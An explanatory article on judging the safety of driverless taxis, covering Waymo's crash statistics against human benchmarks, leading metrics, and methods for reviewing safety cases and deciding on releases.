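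The developer saves ten years by assuming that its simulations and tests predict deaths well, but road driving was meant partly to check that assumption. Conservative Bayesian inference is more cautious. The developer states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below the limit, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution consistent with that belief. This requires fewer assumptions but generally saves less driving.

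A short record is more useful for ruling out a disastrous system. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that the death rate is 2 per billion kilometres, but sees a 10% chance that an undiscovered flaw makes it 40. A service with that flaw would average two deaths a year, so one year without a death would reduce the probability of the flaw from 10% to 1.6%. If the flaw made the rate only 8 per billion, twice the limit, a year without a death would reduce the probability only to 7.6%.

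### Waymo's record

Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated web page, covers 271.3 million miles (437 million km) that the company's taxis drove without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its taxis had with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. Its count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

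| Crashes with | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

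The counts in the first three rows are derived from Waymo's published reductions. The Poisson intervals are calculated from those counts, with the human figures taken as exact, so they reflect chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not errors in the human benchmark.

Waymo's method has been peer-reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles through January 2025. Collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most, with 96% fewer injury crashes (interval 87–99%) and 91% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment (76–98%). Waymo was not significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types. In the newer data, Waymo's smallest significant reduction in injury crashes is for front-to-rear collisions. Waymo had 88 of these, and human drivers would have had 169.

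Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers. They read the crash reports that operators had to file with NHTSA from July 2021 to 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Of the 736 crashes, 22% clearly or possibly met that test. Driverless Waymo vehicles accounted for 64 of the crashes that met it, over about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% lower (interval 60–75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68–89%).

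Small samples can give misleading results. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% higher than human drivers', based on only two crashes in about 555,000 miles. Waymo's rate of crashes involving cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, with an interval from 62% lower to more than three times as high. Waymo's later 86% reduction in cyclist injury crashes doesn't contradict that earlier figure, because it comes from more than five times the distance.

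### Which kinds of harm the data can settle

The data on Waymo are strong enough to show fewer injury crashes and airbag deployments on surface streets in the cities it has served. The reduction in serious injuries is also far too large to be due to chance, although three crashes are too few to show much about how those injuries happen. The comparison doesn't cover freeways or significant snow.

The evidence on deaths is still inconclusive. Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers in Waymo's areas are involved in 22 fatal crashes per billion miles. That rate gives an average of 1.1 over 50 million miles, so a system no safer than human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of matching Waymo's record of none. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes on average. A system half as dangerous would average three, but human drivers would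 also have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to test fatalities and doesn't report them separately. The company has driven nearly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed, but their figure assumed no deaths.

A developer could try to predict deaths from less serious crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers had one fatal crash for about every 68 with a nonfatal injury. If the example service had 20 injury crashes a year, the developer would use that ratio to predict about 0.3 deaths a year, which is over the service's limit. But the ratio may be wrong for an ADS. There could be far fewer deaths per injury if most injuries happened when other drivers ran into slow taxis from behind, or more if the taxis occasionally failed to brake when travelling at full speed. Koopman and Widen also warn that a faulty software update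 could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a separate check because they don't depend on whether anybody called the police. In a 2024 study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no bodily-injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a follow-up over 25.3 million miles and reports reductions of 88% for property damage and 92% for bodily injury, both statistically significant.

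The follow-up also compared Waymo with people driving recent cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, and the reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%. This is better evidence that the computer itself drives well, and it makes it unlikely that Koopman and Widen's "risk subsidy" from safer cars explains most of the difference.

These were third-party liability claims, so they mainly measure harm for which somebody held the insured party responsible. A fleet that other drivers often ran into could have few such claims but many crashes. The claims data are most useful together with counts of all crashes.

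### Other operators

Other companies publish little or no mileage, and American federal rules don't require them to. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, but couldn't calculate a crash rate from them. They judged that Cruise's vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor to 22% of those crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023.

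*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving, which doesn't require mileage data. A language model sorted operators' crash descriptions into the categories that NHTSA uses for human crashes. Collisions in which one vehicle turned across another's path, such as during a left turn, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was between 0.19 and 0.56.

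A small share does not imply a low rate. Left-turn crashes could be a small share of an operator's crashes because it avoids left turns or has many crashes of other kinds. Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes under Jang's broader definition and nearly all of them under the stricter one. The developer of the example service therefore could not cite these results, or Waymo's, to show that its own taxis were safe. Waymo's results show that it has achieved low injury rates with its own system and operating practices.

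### How fair the comparison is

The human benchmark depends heavily on which roads are included. Waymo uses crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties it serves, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. Teoh and colleagues also exclude freeways but use whole urbanized areas. After the same correction for unreported crashes, the two injury benchmarks are nearly equal in Phoenix (about 2.0 per million miles) and Los Angeles (about 2.5).

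In San Francisco, however, Waymo's benchmark is 6.7, while the IIHS figure would be about 1.9. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's taxis have driven mostly on denser streets. With the IIHS benchmark, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes there would be 64% instead of 90%. Waymo's figure is probably closer to the truth because dense areas tend to have more crashes per mile, but its estimate of the remaining risk relative to human drivers depends heavily on the adjustment for where its taxis drive.

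Neither study matches Waymo and human driving by time of day, because human mileage by hour is not available. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If this difference is because Waymo does more of its driving late at night, when crash rates are higher, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for them. This adjustment cannot explain the result, because Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be 74% without it, instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust its benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably favour the human drivers.

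Raw crash counts can make an automated fleet look worse than it is because they include very minor collisions. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. People also often compare crashes with crashed vehicles by mistake. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's crash rate counts each of its vehicles that crashed, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look about 80% worse than it should.

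Empty taxis bias injury comparisons in Waymo's favor, because a crash can't injure an occupant who isn't there. Nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample were empty. Jang estimates that occupancy explains about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's reduction in airbag deployments is as large as its reduction in injuries. Empty vehicles are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction in injuries.

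### Fault, independence and software versions

Counting all crashes avoids judging fault, which would often rely on the operator's own account. Jang found signs of a problem with those accounts. In 26 crashes, recorded contact areas indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle, but the language model reached the same conclusion from the operators' descriptions in only 7 of them. Using the contact areas, Jang found that automated vehicles hit the vehicle ahead about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

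That ratio could look good because the automated vehicles brake abruptly and cause others to hit them. The IIHS results suggest that this effect is not large for Waymo. Other drivers rear-ended its vehicles 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven ones, although the interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often.

The studies are only partly independent of Waymo. The company produced the largest one, worked with Swiss Re on the insurance studies and supplied the mileage for all the studies. Two of the three IIHS authors had also written guidelines with Waymo employees for such comparisons. But a mileage error could reverse the IIHS result only if Waymo had driven less than a third of the distance it claims. Missing crash reports are harder to rule out. Operators must by law report crashes, but NHTSA imposed a consent order on Cruise in 2024 for failing to report fully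 on a crash in which its vehicle dragged a pedestrian.

The current software may also differ from the software that drove most of the miles. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases and points out that researchers have similarly pooled data on automatic emergency braking from different manufacturers. It drove almost four-fifths of its miles after January 2025, so the average mostly reflects fairly recent versions. But pooling could hide a new release that drives worse. Koopman and Widen consider adding up miles across updates an unsolved problem.

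Suppose the example service releases new software every three months. Each version drives 12.5 million km, so even with no deaths, the bound for that version would be 60 times the limit. Injury crashes would be more informative. At the injury rates on Waymo's page, human drivers would have about 29 injury crashes over that distance, and a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about 5. The developer could detect a large increase in injury crashes within one release, but would have to argue separately that miles driven by earlier versions are relevant to the current version's risk of deaths.

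### Near-crashes and other leading metrics

Crashes, injuries and deaths are lagging metrics, because they count harm after it has happened. Leading metrics count precursors, such as near-crashes and risky behaviour, which are more common. Developers use several of them:

- Time to collision is the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a taxi travels at 15 m/s, 20 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, it is 4 seconds.
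- Distance headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead. It can reveal a danger that time to collision misses, because a taxi 2 m behind a car at the same speed isn't closing the gap at all.
- Hard braking counts decelerations above a set value.
- Rule violations include running red lights and failing to yield.

None of these measures has a fixed relationship to harm. A taxi that brakes hard for a child who runs into the road has responded well, but one that brakes hard for an ordinary red light probably detected it late. If engineers reduced hard braking by making the taxis brake more gently in every situation, the metric would improve, but more pedestrians might be hurt. Some rule violations also reduce danger, as in the earlier example of the broken-down van.

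A developer who relies on a leading metric needs evidence that it predicts crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission reported a test of such metrics on the SHRP2 recordings of everyday driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the data included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance headway distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision.

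The area under the curve is the probability that the metric rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect metric 1. Distance headway therefore rates the crash as more dangerous in about 88 out of 100 such pairs.

A metric with that score is of limited use for judging individual events, because it might catch 80% of crashes while also flagging 20% of normal driving. Suppose the example service divides a year's driving into 10 million short stretches, 10 of which end in a crash. The metric would flag 8 of those 10, along with about 2 million stretches that don't end in a crash. The developer could still use the overall share of flagged driving to compare two software releases, if it had evidence that releases with a higher share later have more crashes.

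The Commission's result doesn't provide that evidence. The gap to another vehicle is almost certain to be small just before a collision, so telling crashes from normal driving is easier than predicting which fleet will crash more. The data also describe human drivers. An ADS that reacts faster could follow more closely at the same risk, while one that sometimes fails to detect cyclists could still keep a safe distance from cars. The Commission plans to analyse more datasets and collect field data.

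The metric also has to match the crashes the fleet has. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and in the IIHS sample other drivers caused most of the impacts by running into Waymo's vehicles. The gap in front of a taxi is a poor measure of that risk. The example service would do better to record the gap behind each taxi and how often the taxi brakes for no apparent reason.

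### Why disengagement counts lost favour

A disengagement occurs when a test driver takes over from the system or the system hands back control. California required companies testing with a driver on board to report disengagements every year, and journalists used the reports to rank developers by how far their vehicles drove between disengagements.

Rankings of companies by their rate of disengagements, in which the safety driver takes over from the system, mostly reflected how and where the companies tested. Suppose one company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt. They do so 100 times in 100,000 km, and 2 of those disengagements prevent a collision. Another company tells its drivers to wait, and they take over 10 times in the same distance, but 5 of those disengagements prevent a collision. The second company has a tenth as many disengagements, but without a driver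 its system would have had two and a half times as many of these collisions. Such rankings also reward a developer for testing on easy roads or discouraging its drivers from intervening.

Individual disengagements can still be useful evidence. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers examine them to work out what the vehicle would have done if the driver had not taken over, and whether it would have crashed. The answer depends on a simulation of how other road users would have reacted.

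The count also has no direct equivalent for a taxi with no one at the wheel. An operator can count requests for remote assistance instead, but it can reduce that number by setting its taxis to send fewer requests, even when they need help.

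## Checking whether the argument holds

Once the developer of the example service has finished its safety case, a reviewer has to decide whether the evidence supports the top claim. The reviewer may be a colleague from another department, a hired assessor or an official at an approval authority.

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had written or assessed such cases in various industries. All 19 used some form of peer or independent review, 12 had used defeaters and 9 used checklists. Only 5 described reviewing the reasoning one step at a time, the kind of review most likely to find a weak inference.

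### Scope, assumptions and missing topics

The reviewer first checks what the case covers. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends that the top claim identify the versions of the system and its models, the operating domain, who has authority over the system, and the criteria for acceptable risk. Versions are easy to overlook. If the claim is about release 12 of the taxi software but most of the simulations ran release 11, the developer needs to argue that the changes don't affect the results.

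It also helps to list every assumption in one place, with the branches that depend on it. The left-turn argument, the choice of routes and the plan for remote assistance might all rely on the same map of bus lanes. A reviewer who read each branch separately could accept the map three times without noticing that an outdated entry for one street would weaken all three branches.

Checklists help to find missing topics, and practitioners often build them from standards such as UL 4600. The *Safety Case Framework* (2021) from Zenzic, which coordinates British test sites for automated vehicles, offers guidance specifically for reviewers. It covers an operational safety case, a system safety case and a security case, and includes topics such as route selection, operator training and change control. A closed-site trial with a safety driver mainly needs a risk assessment and a method statement, while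 a trial without a conventional safety driver generally needs everything in the guidance. The guidance doesn't impose a format, because no approach is universally recognised as the best. It applies only to research trials, so a reviewer of the example service could borrow its topics but would need a stricter standard for a commercial launch.

A checklist can't show that what the developer wrote about a topic is true. A safety case could pass the check because it has a section on cleaning the cameras, even if they are cleaned only weekly and get dirty in a day.

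### Going through each inference

Diemert and colleagues describe the iTest method, in which the reviewer isolates each step of the argument and asks four questions about it. Is the step properly formed? Are its premises acceptable? Is the reasoning acceptable? Is it justified to accept the conclusion?

In the repaired left-turn argument, for example, goal G6 allows at most 0.5 collisions a year with oncoming drivers who break the rules. The evidence is a camera survey that indicates 300 encounters a year, and 5,000 simulated encounters without a collision. These figures give a 95% upper bound of about 0.18 collisions a year, which is within the limit. But if the developer filmed only in summer, when the university was closed, the true number of encounters could be much higher. At 900 a year, the bound would be 0.54, which is over the limit. The reviewer should not accept G6 until the developer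 has filmed in term time.

Checking an argument is slow. Diemert and colleagues mention an industrial case with about 500 nodes. At half an hour per node, a reviewer would need 250 hours.

*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) proposes a faster way to assess safety cases. Wagner, who co-wrote the Open Autonomy framework, considers methods for evaluating safety cases underdeveloped compared with the effort that has gone into constructing them. The proposed method's three stages include tracing the argument to safety cases that other experts have already reviewed, such as Open Autonomy's, and then judging the quality of the evidence through a structured process.

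Wagner applied the method to safety cases from several developers of automated vehicles, who could refine their cases during development. Wagner reports that the method makes assessments efficient, links the argument clearly to industry standards and reveals potential gaps early. A developer who learns of a gap before the design is final can still change the vehicle.

Tracing saves the most effort when a developer's argument closely follows the reviewed one, because the assessor can then focus on the differences. But any gap in the reviewed argument, such as Open Autonomy's lack of cybersecurity claims in 2024, may carry over to every case that assessors compare with it. A matching claim can also depend on different conditions. For example, an argument that a truck can safely stop on a motorway shoulder doesn't transfer to a taxi in a narrow street. To find out how much the method misses,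 a second team could assess some of the same cases without it and compare the gaps each team found.

### Scoring the claims and the evidence

The method that Schnelle and colleagues developed at Waymo starts at the bottom of the safety case. They posted it as a preprint in June 2025 and presented it at an SAE conference in April 2026. Assessors use detailed tables to score each claim for two kinds of support:

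- Procedural support: the company has formally specified a process for meeting the claim.
- Implementation support: the company has shown that it applied the process.

Reviewers also assess the status of each piece of evidence separately from how well it supports the claim, because a test report can be complete and approved but still provide little support.

In the example service, one claim is that staff correctly labelled the 300,000 recorded left turns. Written instructions and a rule that a second person checks every batch would provide procedural support. If the records showed that someone had checked only two batches out of ten, implementation support would be weak, and the developer would have to do the missing checks. Conversely, an engineer may have checked every batch without a rule requiring it. The labels would then probably be good, but nobody would have ensured that the next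 set will be.

A claim can score well for both how clearly its supporting process is specified and how closely the developer followed it, and still be false. The developer could specify a process for simulating left turns and follow it exactly, but if every simulated driver obeyed the lane markings, the result would not apply to drivers who don't. Averaging the scores can also hide a serious failure. If 99 claims had full marks and the claim that the brakes work had zero, the average would still be 99%.

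Schnelle and colleagues describe their assessment as "not conclusive on its own". It is a starting point for Waymo's broader Case Credibility Assessment, and Waymo mainly uses the results internally, to decide what to improve. The paper also covers who should govern the assessments and when to carry them out.

A reviewer can judge the strength of a piece of evidence by asking how likely it would be if the claim were false. If a dangerous taxi would pass a simulated pedestrian test 90% of the time and a safe one 95% of the time, a pass is weak evidence that a taxi is safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an attempt to use this approach on a safety case for an AI model. The two people who tried it found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but its outputs were not directly useful. The probabilities were highly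 subjective, and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Reviewers of a vehicle's safety case would probably also learn more from asking the question than from the number they calculate.

### Who does the reviewing

Outside reviews differ in what they examine. According to a Waymo statement quoted in CleanTechnica (2025), the inspection company TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case programme. The auditors read policy documents on tasks from writing claims to identifying evidence, and interviewed staff to check that they applied those policies consistently. This gives outsiders some reason to trust Waymo's procedures, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular claim about the vehicles is true. An auditor can confirm that engineers followed the procedure for validating a simulator without checking whether its pedestrians behave realistically.

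The reviewers of a safety case may also have helped to write it. According to FreightWaves' *Torc partners with EdgeCase to develop comprehensive driverless safety case*, Edge Case Research was helping the truck developer Torc with its safety case and also conducting independent assessments of it. An adviser who knows the system can find problems earlier than a stranger. But a firm that recommended the structure of the argument would later have to criticise its own recommendation, and it may be hoping for more work from the client.

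A developer could reduce this conflict by using an adviser during development and a different firm for the final assessment. The final assessor should choose which branches of the argument to examine, have access to the underlying data and receive the same fee whatever the verdict. The safety case should also name everyone who reviewed it and state what each examined, so that an authority doesn't mistake a process audit for an assessment of the whole argument.

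### Searching for defeaters

An author who wants to finish a safety case has little reason to look for flaws in it. *Assurance 2.0*, by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, therefore makes a systematic search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) part of the method. Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would overturn its conclusion.

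Diemert and colleagues describe three perspectives in Assurance 2.0. From the positive perspective, the author builds a sound argument and weighs the evidence for it. From the negative perspective, the author or reviewer looks for reasons the argument might be wrong. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that they can develop these doubts into counterclaims, or even into complete cases against the original. The residual perspective covers the remaining doubts, which somebody has to accept explicitly before the case is complete.

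Part of the record for the left-turn argument might look like this:

| Defeater | What it challenges | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera survey took place only in summer | The figure of 300 encounters a year | Film again in term time | Open |
| Simulated drivers brake sooner than real ones when a taxi stops in front of them | The 5,000 simulated encounters | Correct the drivers using filmed encounters and run the tests again | Resolved |
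| The same staff labelled the recordings and checked the labels | The detection results | Have an outside firm relabel a sample | Open |
| A driver fleeing the police might come the wrong way down the street | The list of situations | None beyond normal emergency braking, because this is very rare | Accepted as a residual doubt |

The reviewer should check how the open entries could affect the top claim. The first could push the collision rate over its limit, so the developer should resolve it before launch. The reviewer should also question the last entry, because "very rare" is itself a claim that needs evidence.

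Diemert and colleagues interviewed someone whose organisation had written a safety case for every release of its product. When the organisation first searched for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, and about 12 were not easy to fix. This is one person's recollection, and an ordinary review by fresh readers might have found some of the same problems. Still, it suggests that a safety case can go through several releases with serious flaws that nobody has looked for.

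Practitioners also told Diemert and colleagues that they don't know when to stop searching for defeaters, which are possible reasons to doubt the argument. An engineer analysing component failures can stop at the end of the parts list, but there is no such list of possible doubts. Practitioners disagree about whether to keep defeaters that have been resolved. Some keep them as a record of problems found and solved, while others fear that readers unfamiliar with the method will treat them as signs of weakness.

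Researchers disagree about whether resolving a defeater should increase confidence or only restore it to its earlier level. One method increases confidence as the proportion of resolved defeaters rises. But a team that has resolved 18 out of 20 could reach 38 out of 40 by adding 20 trivial doubts and answering them, without making the vehicles any safer.

### Assurance 2.0 for a self-driving vehicle

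*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, by researchers at the University of Warwick and the British company Wayve, applies Assurance 2.0 to a vehicle that drives with a single neural network. The argument first replaces the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements, and adds a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct.

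The team then divides the work into 15 stages across requirements, testing and post-deployment monitoring. For each stage it considers people, tools, methods, materials and the organisational environment, and adds a claim about how to measure the quality of each. This produces at least 150 smaller cases before anyone adds a defeater, so the team created spreadsheet templates to manage them.

The case study covers three parts of the argument for Wayve's system. The evidence about the people involved in testing consists of their résumés and a report confirming that each is qualified. The evidence about monitoring after release consists of documents describing the company's techniques, along with audit reports. This evidence could help a reviewer find a missing process, but these parts contain little evidence about how the vehicle drives.

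The argument depends heavily on the side claim about the requirements, because a vehicle can meet every requirement and still hit somebody in a situation that no requirement covers. In the case study, the evidence that the ODD requirements are complete is a review report. To assess that report, a reviewer would have to know how its writers searched for missing requirements. The templates also have columns for claims, evidence and measurements but none for defeaters, although defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0.

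The team acknowledges that its measurement criteria are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence. It plans to look for ways to quantify confidence.

### Putting a number on confidence

If the top claim needs 20 independent sub-claims to be true, and the reviewer is 99% confident in each, the confidence in all of them together is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

To be 99% confident in the top claim, the reviewer would need to be about 99.95% confident in each sub-claim. With 150 sub-claims at 99% confidence each, the combined confidence would be only 22%.

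The figure of 0.82 is the probability that all 20 sub-claims are true. It doesn't imply that the taxis have an 18% chance of crashing, because a false sub-claim might make the service only slightly more dangerous than the developer thinks. The figure also depends on whether the doubts are related. If all the sub-claims would fail for the same reason, such as a faulty simulator, the combined confidence could be as high as 0.99. In the worst case it would be 0.80.

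Bayesian networks can represent such relationships. Suppose a reviewer is initially 80% confident that the left turns meet their limit. The taxis would pass the simulation 95% of the time if that were true, and 30% of the time if it were false. A pass raises the reviewer's confidence to 93%. If a second, independent simulator is equally accurate, another pass raises it to 98%. But if both simulators use the same model of oncoming drivers and would always agree, the second pass should not raise confidence further. If the network omits that connection, the reviewer will be overconfident. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise advises against pooling evidence without considering dependence and common causes of failure.

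Subjective logic separates disbelief from lack of knowledge. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* calculates a reviewer's opinion of a claim from *r* pieces of evidence for it and *s* pieces against it:

- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
- uncertainty = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

*W*, usually 2, sets how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty. With 98 pieces of evidence for a claim and none against it, belief is 0.98, disbelief is 0 and uncertainty is 0.02. Dividing the uncertainty equally between true and false gives a probability of 0.99 that the claim is true.

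With no evidence, the probability would be 0.5 and the uncertainty 1. With 49 pieces of evidence for the claim and 49 against, the probability would also be 0.5, but the uncertainty would be only 0.02. The probability alone would not show whether the developer needs to collect evidence, as in the first case, or find out why the evidence conflicts, as in the second.

The paper then assigns an operation to each kind of link in the argument. One multiplies opinions when a goal needs several claims to be true, another combines independent evidence for the same claim, and a third averages evidence that overlaps. For each inference, the reviewer must also estimate how likely the conclusion is if the premise is true, and how likely it is if the premise is false. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses the same logic to update confidence while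 a system is operating.

The results can be very sensitive to settings that nobody can check. If the reviewer chose 10 for *W* instead of 2, the same 98 pieces of evidence would give a probability of about 0.95, and the combined confidence for 20 such claims would fall from 0.82 to 0.39.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 published methods for quantifying confidence. According to Diemert and colleagues, the pair tried to reproduce the methods' worked examples and mostly either failed or got implausible results. They concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for deploying a critical system.

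Of the 19 practitioners interviewed, 13 also had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, and only 2 had used one on a real system. One interviewee warned that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". The methods also need a lot of input. One requires four numbers for each claim at the bottom of the tree and three for each claim above. A case with 300 bottom claims and 200 higher ones would need 1,800 numbers, most of which would be guesses.

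Bloomfield and Rushby expect Graydon and Holloway's findings not to apply to Assurance 2.0, which requires the author to make the argument logically sound before assessing confidence in it. They also argue that no single measurement can capture confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to propose thresholds that suit the system and the risks of deploying it. Checking the logic first should prevent some absurd results, such as high confidence in a conclusion that doesn't follow, but the probabilities are still just as subjective.

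Confidence estimates are more useful for comparing weaknesses in the argument than for deciding whether to launch. If a reviewer is 99% confident in 19 claims and 80% confident in one, the combined confidence is 66%. Raising the weak claim to 99% would bring it to 82%, while raising all the others to 100% would bring it only to 80%. The developer should therefore work on the weak claim first, even if the reviewer's estimates are slightly off.

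### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Leveson has also criticised GSN for focusing on an argument's structure and giving little guidance on whether its content is valid. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes the related criticism that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance because they are very hard to write adequately or review effectively.

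The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people working on it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They left many hazards open or unclassified, and the firm hired as independent adviser approved the work without checking it properly.

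Defenders can reply that these are reasons to write and review safety cases better. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them, but as shorter and clearer documents called "risk cases". Searching for defeaters directly addresses confirmation bias, provided that the people doing it are free to delay a launch. Seven of the interviewed practitioners said that problems with safety culture were a barrier to assessing confidence. Some organisations avoid such assessments because the results may be unwelcome.

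There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Diemert and colleagues found relatively few empirical studies, partly because companies keep their safety cases confidential. Most of the research relies on practitioners' opinions. In the interviews, 17 of the 19 people said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, and 3 had also seen it do harm. Only 6 of the 19 had used the results to support a decision to deploy a system. The researchers recruited people from their own professional networks who had worked on safety cases, so the sample probably favours people who believe in the method.

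The evidence on whether assessors agree is also weak. Nine of the practitioners were concerned that different people reach different results, but the interviews didn't measure how often this happens. A developer could measure agreement by giving the same case to two reviewers who don't confer. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. A standard statistical estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The reviewers have found 25 between them, so about 5 probably remain. The estimate would also help the developer decide roughly when to stop searching for defeaters. It would be too low if both reviewers tended to miss the same kind of flaw, so they should have different backgrounds.

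## Deciding to release and monitoring afterwards

After a safety case passes review, someone must still decide whether to put the vehicles on the road. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that this decision was harder than producing more evidence. The participants reported no generally effective way to set acceptance criteria. One noted that choosing a top-level threshold may involve ethical, legal and organisational judgement.

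Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the company's release procedure, which applies the same review to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle platforms.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò and eight colleagues at Waymo list the criteria the company reviews before a release. They don't sort the criteria into numbers and judgements, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

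| Criterion | What Waymo checks | Number or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and brought each cause within its risk target | Both |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do | Mostly judgement |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each requirement, and how much any failure matters | Both |
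| Collision avoidance testing | How the system compares with a reference driver when somebody else creates the danger | Number |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, against a human benchmark | Number |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, strandings and slow driving | Number |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and rates of violations, with a closer look at selected events | Mostly number |
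| Vulnerable road users | All results that concern pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Mostly judgement |
| High severity | Coverage of, and performance in, situations that could badly injure someone | Both |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with software bugs, judged by their worst plausible outcome | Both |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve risks above "very low" within a set time | Both |
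| Field safety | Whether monitoring finds new risks and the company can act on them, if necessary by suspending service | Mostly judgement |

The numerical criteria also depend on judgement. Waymo predicts a collision rate by combining actual collisions with simulated versions of events that could have ended differently, and somebody has to decide how far to trust the simulations. This paper, like Waymo's 2023 paper, leaves out the targets. Favarò's team argues that industry and regulators first need to agree on which metrics to use. That is a good reason not to propose an industry-wide minimum, but Waymo could still publish its own targets.

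The team also thinks it is currently impossible to combine all sources of harm into one risk figure, so people have to weigh the twelve results against each other.

### When a release misses a target

At Waymo, each test method has an owner who recommends targets and reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation begins and later decides on the release.

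A missed target doesn't automatically stop a release. No criterion formally outranks the others. A single failing indicator seldom leads Waymo to judge the risk unreasonable, although single events have blocked entire deployments. The board can also approve a release with conditions, such as excluding dense fog, introducing the software to a few vehicles at a time, capping the fleet's total mileage or allowing more of that mileage in one city than another.

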